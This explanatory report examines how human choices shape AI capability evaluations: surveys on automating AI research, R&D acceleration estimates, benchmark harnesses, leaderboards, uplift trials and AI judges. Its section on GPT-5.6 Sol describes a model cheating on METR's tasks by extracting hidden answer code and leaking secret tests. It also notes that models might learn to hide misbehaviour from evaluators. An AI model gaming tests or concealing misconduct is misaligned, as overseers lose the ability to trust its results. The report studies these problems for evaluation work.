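METR also objected to the wording, because employees could see from the title and opening line what was at stake, and the decisive question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. It rated this a minor issue, along with the follow-up and the small number of respondents. It considered a different problem more significant: people may be bad at such estimates, particularly when they have to guess how much better a model could become with tools that do not exist yet, and when they have not used the model for long.

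Two further objections apply to the argument Anthropic built on the survey. The company used AI research as an early proxy for research in general, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate dangerous work in biology or other fields either. METR thought this assumption was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it. The second objection is that progress could become much faster even without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

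METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model and results from an index of benchmark scores. These made a low risk more believable, but to agree that the risk was very low, METR also needed outside evidence. It used its own tests of the model and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

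Anthropic did not yet have those months of public use as evidence when it released the model. They vindicate its prediction, but they don't show that the survey was a sound basis for making it. METR marked none of its objections as "critical", a label it reserved for problems that would make it disagree with the conclusion. But it added that without the outside evidence it would probably have used the label for some of them. The absence of critical issues is therefore weak evidence that the survey was good.

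In its updated review, METR dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One was the miscounted answer. The other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the question, which made the survey's result sound slightly stronger than it was.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

METR's doubts about surveys came partly from a randomised trial it ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They expected the tools to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

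These programmers overestimated the AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing a colleague than they thought, so the trial gives no reason to suspect that they were wrong to rule this out. But it does undermine the idea that people can tell from experience roughly how much a model helps them, because the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work.

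The 19% figure is out of date. It came from early-2025 tools and from people who knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little, and its margin of error ran from 2% to 39%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to newer data from a second study of the same question, which began in August 2025. In that study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also taken part in the first study, and 4% less for new recruits. The margins of error for both estimates included no effect.

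METR trusted these figures less than the old one because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the study probably understated the benefit. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to recruit a comparison group, and researchers have to rely on people's opinions again.

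Anthropic's staff have made increasingly strong claims about how much AI helps them. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people, and found that staff could fully hand over at most 20% of their work to Claude, according to Shibu's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025). By the autumn of 2026, employees who used its strongest internal model claimed in informal Slack polls to be around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as an average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto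 freno a la IA* (2026).

A twelvefold gain for individuals can produce a much smaller one for the company. Suppose that staff spend 55% of the time needed to improve a model on work they can now do 12 times as fast, and the other 45% on waiting for training runs and making decisions, which take as long as before. The whole process would be about twice as fast. Even if staff did their part a hundred times as fast, it would be only 2.2 times as fast. The twelvefold figure therefore can't be dismissed for being larger than the company's overall gain, although this doesn't show that the figure is right.

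Counting finished work avoids relying on anyone's memory, but interpreting the count still requires judgement. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

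A common formula in economics shows how much the estimated gain in output depends on such assumptions. If output grows with the square root of two equally weighted inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, then eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.8. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. If code matters half as much as everything else, that fourfold increase multiplies output by 1.6.

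### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for when the pace of AI research becomes dangerous, set above the threshold for replacing a junior researcher. It measured the pace in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

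Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since the February report. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. METR calls it an early warning threshold, so crossing it means that these precautions are due, not that a catastrophe is likely.

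Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October, with access to much of its internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

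"Two years of progress in one" compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, while "twice as fast as without AI" compares it with the pace in a hypothetical present where nobody uses AI. A company could double its pace by hiring more people or having a good idea, without any help from AI. It could also use AI heavily and only keep up its old pace because the remaining discoveries had become harder to make. Only the second comparison measures AI research acceleration in the strict sense, and nobody can observe the hypothetical present it relies on.

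### How the answer moves

METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could well be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can follow only part of the reasoning.

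The part they can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its estimate depends on what goes into the comparison.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
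| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included in the index | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 times |

The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known blog, and the 1.7 comes from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The statistical margin of error on the main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even if the method is accepted, the data are too imprecise to show whether the pace has doubled. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based also on everything else it saw.

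The estimated increase in pace depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 points a year and used to rise by 10, the pace is 1.9 times what it was. If the 10 came from an unusually slow period and 13 would have been normal, the pace is less than 1.5 times the normal rate. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The lower figure for all developers may have a similar cause. An index of this kind estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models that have taken it, so adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

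The index covers only tasks whose results are easy to check. AI companies can train their models most effectively on such tasks, so the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

Scores from unreleased models matter because a one-time jump and a steady acceleration look alike at first. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 5. That year's gain is 15, which looks like 1.5 times the old pace, but the next year's gain will be 10 again. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blogger's commentary on METR's findings, anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos had been such a jump, but the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models made that argument hard to maintain. Outsiders could not have found this out because they do not have those scores.

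The timing also makes the disagreement about July less damning for Anthropic. The company finished training one of its unreleased models that month, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October. By November, METR knew how all three had performed. When Anthropic wrote its August report, at least one of them had not finished training. A careful person could have judged in August that the threshold was some way off, then concluded in November that it might already have been crossed.

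Attributing the acceleration to AI is the least certain step. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough can't account for how long the acceleration has lasted. With the 80% figure, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Research is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, even though it is twice as fast as it used to be. For research to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, with the same 80%, the overall pace would have to be almost 2.7 times the old one, which is near the top of METR's range.

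On these figures, Anthropic could be right that its AI had not doubled the speed of research, and METR could be right that the company was making two years of progress in one. The calculation assumes AI gave no help in the earlier period, but it did. If AI had already made research 10% faster then, the 1.7 becomes 1.8. METR had the full wording of the threshold and said only that meeting it was "plausible" for July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy. She wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

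METR also relied partly on Anthropic's staff. It interviewed about 15 employees, drew on the company's internal surveys, and worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data for METR and commented on its analysis. METR reported that the interviews and surveys were "consistent with" a doubling due to AI, which is a modest claim, since they may be consistent with other figures too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

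The evaluators seem to have found more acceleration than they had predicted, which is some evidence that any fear of fast progress did not bias their result. According to the blogger's commentary, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded for the company. He is also its responsible scaling officer and oversees the policy that contains its thresholds. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He stressed METR's finding that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but promised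 a report within weeks on the company's pace and on where it stood against its policy.

METR returned to the subject on 20 November with tests of models that anyone can use. As *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) indicates by its name, the difficulty that pushed Anthropic towards surveys also affects outside testers.

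### Milestones that developers award themselves

Anthropic has also tried to replace its employees' opinions with ratings from a model. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

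A model owns no shares in the company, has no colleagues to please, and can rate thousands of pieces of work by the same instructions. But it may systematically overrate work like its own, and someone at Anthropic had to define "leads". The February index, which was below 1%, provides a partial check on this bias. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading one piece of work in ten that month, those errors alone would have pushed the index above 1%. A general tendency to overrate Claude therefore can't explain the 26%, provided that the same model applied the same instructions in both months and the work had not become harder to classify. Employees could test this by rating a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

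Even an accurate index would not show how much faster research had become. Claude might lead a quarter of the work because it is ten times as fast as the researchers at that work, or because it is slightly cheaper and they prefer to spend their time on the rest.

The August risk report also includes a section for Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, so the reviewer belongs to the family of models being assessed. The review may still catch mistakes in the reasoning, which readers can check for themselves. But Claude's agreement with the assessment is very weak evidence that it is correct, because a misaligned model would also have good reason to agree.

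No outside party has assessed OpenAI's best-known claim about its own progress either. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028.

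Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. This does not contradict the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and an intern may need help. But these tasks are much shorter than a few days, and the agents would probably need help more often with longer ones. Whether the agents count as doing the work depends on how much help a person may give before it becomes the person's work, and OpenAI decided that itself.

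An intern is not the same as the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's survey, and OpenAI tested a newer generation of models. But the two companies asked similar questions and had opposite interests in the answer. A yes would have triggered new safeguards at Anthropic, which followed up with the five employees who had not said no. For OpenAI, a yes meant that it had met a public deadline three weeks early.

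## How testers' choices change AI results

Automatic tests depend on human judgement too, though less obviously than staff surveys do. A computer runs the tests and counts the successes, but people decide what counts as a success, what software the model may use and which scores to publish. These choices can make a score several times higher, and independent testers also have to make them.

### How to count a run in which the model cheated

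METR faced such a choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Its main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then works out the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

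GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests its answer would have to pass. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

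| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule for scoring a run in which the model cheats is defensible. METR normally records a failure because the model has not done the task, but the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting the run as a success credits the model for finding a loophole, which isn't the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving the run out is fair only if the remaining runs are typical of the model's ability.

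How testers count cheating changes a model's success rate, as does the choice to drop crashed or refused runs. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times, solves it twice, fails three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are dropped, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the 70% rate would count the task as one the model can do.

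METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. When it left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, the longest of which take about a day. The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the chance that the rule is wrong. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a tester who used different wording might have seen much less cheating.

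METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an argument from the trend is least reliable for an exceptionally capable model, which is the kind a threshold is meant to identify.

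METR found it partly reassuring that the model cheated so openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported similar incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Another evaluator could interpret the same logs as a warning about this model.

Some choices change results less. When METR moved to its current set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). It left out models that were no longer available, that needed different scaffolding or that were too weak, compared with other models of their time, to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones.

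### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the aim and the rules by trying things. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two different harnesses (another name for scaffolding). The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

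The harnesses differed in what the model could retain. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes to itself as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The difference matters because a player has to learn the game from its own earlier moves.

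ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows because each is the best in its column. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the gap between their scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, so adding a fixed number of points can't convert one harness's scores into the other's.

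The Standard score is the one to compare with other companies' models, because every model gets the same plain interface. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under it, so the improvement from Sol to Astra was 55 points. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two harnesses and makes the improvement look like 92 points. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage.

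Any developer who pays for access to the model can use the same memory features, so the higher score isn't fraudulent. It is the better guide to what people could do with Astra, and so to what a safety evaluator should worry about. Other models can also gain from a better harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

Comparisons with people depend on similar choices. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. The score is lower because it also depends on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level.

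### A low score may mean little effort

OpenAI had complained about the older harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Its staff found in the logs that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept forgetting what it had learned. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

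OpenAI sells the model and recommends that evaluators use its settings, so it isn't neutral. It acknowledges that ARC Prize chose the plain harness to expose models' weaknesses and keep comparisons fair. But both scores came from the same model on the same games, so the first clearly understated what the model could do.

OpenAI looked for a fault because the score seemed too low. A developer that gets a low score on a test of weapons knowledge has much less reason to look, since a low score means fewer safeguards. As with New York's exams, checking only the unwelcome results skews the outcome even if everyone is honest.

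Sometimes all that testers have left out is an instruction to check the work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. GPT-5 often lost marks for obvious formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, told it to inspect its documents as images before submitting them. They also improved its scaffolding, partly by having it produce four versions and using GPT-5 to pick one. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

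The gain was 5 points here and 25 on the puzzle games, so a reader can't guess how much a score would rise with more effort. It helps to know how many set-ups the testers tried, how much they improved the prompts after reading failed attempts, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

Even sensible efforts to bring out a model's full ability can fail. Evaluators often use a "helpful-only" version of a model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the model's ability. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that on one long virology task the ordinary versions of its models scored higher than the helpful-only ones. An evaluator who had tested only the helpful-only versions would have underestimated the models' ability on that task.

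### Testing in private and publishing the best

Developers can also gain by choosing which of several versions of a model to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

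Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from about two million of these contests. They found that a few developers had tested many versions privately before publishing the score of one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

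Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result, but Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how much. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the gain depends on this spread. It estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

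Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. But a developer who submits several versions and keeps the highest score benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, though part of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

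LMArena considers it good if private tests help developers find their best version, and it probably is for people who will use that version for everyday questions. But voters may prefer a version for its friendly tone or neat layout, and a buyer can learn little from that about whether it gives correct medical advice. New votes remove the part of a score that was due to luck, but they come from the same kind of voter, so they can't correct for the voters' tastes.

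LMArena also pointed out early in the dispute that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, replied that this ignores the main problem, because the developer can still see every version's score before choosing which one to release, and the other scores stay secret.

Both sides have a stake in the argument. Eight of the paper's 13 authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena was defending its main product. It said that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. That should remove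 most of the luck from the score, but the promise doesn't include publishing the scores of the rejected versions.

Published figures can also change. According to TNW, the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics score for a competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Most of the changes favoured OpenAI, but two scores for Anthropic's models went up. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the scaffolding and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain what changed when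 they revise a score.

### Marking a plan that nobody will carry out

Some tests need people from the start, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps with a task by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In 2025 Anthropic used one to find out whether Claude Opus 4 would help somebody with basic technical training to obtain a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven large developers with such a trial.

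The trial worked in steps:

1. Two outside companies supplied the participants, whom Anthropic divided into groups of 8 to 10.
2. Everyone had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon.
3. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, because Anthropic wanted to measure the most that its models could do.
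4. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric, a marking scheme that covers the key steps.
5. Anthropic divided the average score of each group with Claude by that of the control group, and called the result the uplift.

The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8, but judged Opus 4's result too close to that limit to rule out danger. It used its discretion to release the model with stricter safeguards, which made the release more burdensome for the company.

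Dividing by a low score makes the result sensitive to small changes in that score. If Deloitte had given the control group 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have exceeded the limit. The groups were also small. Anthropic reports a spread of ±13 points for both groups. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be between 1.8 and 3.6.

Anthropic also named an uplift of 5 as the level that would create significant additional risk, but no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. The system card mentions a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. A model could reach that if it means a score of 80%, but not if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

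The choice of rubric matters at least as much. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes. A rubric that gave no marks to a plan with a fatal flaw might have scored every group at zero and shown no uplift. Deloitte's rubric gave credit for the parts that people got right, which makes sense if a real attacker could correct the mistakes later. Deloitte had updated the rubric since the previous round of tests, and Anthropic reported an older model's uplift under the new version so readers could compare the models on the same scale. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say whether the graders knew which plans came from people who used Claude.

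Anthropic trusted human marking less in another test, in which experts marked models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. It warned that the scores had low reliability because people had done the marking. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 questions, below the company's threshold of 27, compared with 18 for two earlier and generally weaker models.

### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often expert graders agreed with each other on GDPval. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had produced them, and spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If ties were not allowed, they would have agreed 50% of the time by choosing at random.

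Even with the labels hidden, some answers contained clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert with a favourite model could therefore have recognised its answers, though the paper doesn't show that any did.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than a human professional's. It did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so graders who cared less about layout might have put GPT-5 ahead. Each model's score combined nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, which evens out random disagreements but not a preference most graders share, such as one for attractive slides. OpenAI paid for the test and a competitor won, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's interests decided the ranking.

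Graders still disagree when a judgement is split into small questions. HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, splits the quality of a medical answer into separate criteria, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 such decisions. They scored 0.756 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives roughly 0.5. Physicians who had marked 52 of the original HealthBench cases scored 0.728.

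These rates of disagreement matter little when one model is far better than another, but when a model is close to a capability threshold, a different pair of competent experts could put it on the other side.

### What changes when a model does the marking

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a language model do it. OpenAI trained one to compare work in GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. On the 52 HealthBench cases, AI graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, compared with 0.728 for the physicians. OpenAI doesn't consider its GDPval grader a full substitute for human experts and still recommends using them.

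An AI judge might favour long answers, or answers that resemble its own, including those of other models from the same developer. As a precaution, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a tested model's rank under a second judge when the model and the first judge come from the same developer. A large drop in rank would be a sign of favouritism, although the second judge could have preferences of its own. This check doesn't show how common favouritism is.

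A judge's high rate of agreement with experts can't rule out favouritism, as with unblinded assessors in clinical trials. Suppose that experts compare 1,000 pairs of answers from two companies and prefer each company 500 times, and that a judge built by one of the companies agrees with the experts on 66% of the pairs. If 240 of the judge's 340 disagreements favour the company that built it, that company wins 640 to 360 under the judge's verdicts. To detect this, evaluators have to compare the judge with experts separately for each company's answers.

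*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a check of an AI judge in which three senior physicians marked 159 answers without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. But all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether the judge marks different models' answers by the same standard.

The researchers also had to decide how much agreement was enough. They accepted the judge if its agreement was at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' own, or if the margin of error on its agreement included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet when researchers check fewer answers, because a smaller sample has a wider margin of error.

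An AI judge's results also may not match what people would prefer. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on questions and answers from Chatbot Arena raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test called ArenaHard. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would like the model better. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with those of Chatbot Arena. But a test can rank existing models much as people do and still exaggerate the benefit of a particular kind of training.

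People still choose the AI judge and write its instructions. Among judges that performed about equally well, *JHealthBench-L* gave preference to one that could be run in-house, then to the cheapest commercial one. OpenAI built the judge for GDPval, and Anthropic's models rated how much of its research Claude leads. A developer that dislikes a judge's marks can reword the instructions or try another model, and outsiders won't know unless it publishes the versions it rejected.

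## Outside evaluators and the terms they work under

Outside evaluators can learn which results a developer rejected only if the developer discloses this, and they can tell the public only if their contract allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually share private information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR and Anthropic published some of their terms in 2026, and reporters uncovered parts of other contracts.

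### Reviewing a developer's argument, or building a case

METR reviewed the main claims in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report one at a time. For each claim, it rated whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. Separate ratings allowed METR to accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR was uncertain about one claim, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to call the risk low.

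A review like this can expose bad reasoning, but the developer decides what to argue and which evidence to offer. If it ran eight tests and built its case on six, the reviewer might never hear about the other two. METR could look a little further because Anthropic gave it a private supplement, which included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster research. But METR did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early proxy for other dangerous research, because it knew too little about fields such as cybersecurity.

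In an independent assessment, the evaluator chooses the question and gathers the evidence. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are an example, and its November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models mostly fits the description too. METR picked the questions for that study, but the answers came largely from Anthropic's records and staff. METR would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had not provided a relevant record.

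METR also attacks developers' safeguards. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such results depend less on judgement, because the company can repeat a successful attack. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so METR did not choose this target entirely on its own.

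### From a veto to narrow redactions

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. Anthropic again provided an unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in March and discusses that report's five redactions. Readers worry less about a redaction when someone outside the company has read the missing passage and may comment on it.

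These redactions were in Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic also had power over what METR wrote, under terms METR described in an appendix to its May 2026 review. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review, and let METR tell readers if Anthropic did so. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also veto the whole review, because the two organisations were still trying out the process, but METR wanted later agreements to allow redactions only.

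A veto can mislead readers even if the developer seldom uses it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, three of them damning, and blocks two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, only one of them damning. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say throughout that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if no review had appeared. Anthropic held the same general veto over METR's October review of another section of the August risk report, on misalignment.

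METR had already obtained better terms for a different kind of publication. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered several companies, and none of them had a right to approve it, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR called the change a meaningful improvement, but warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

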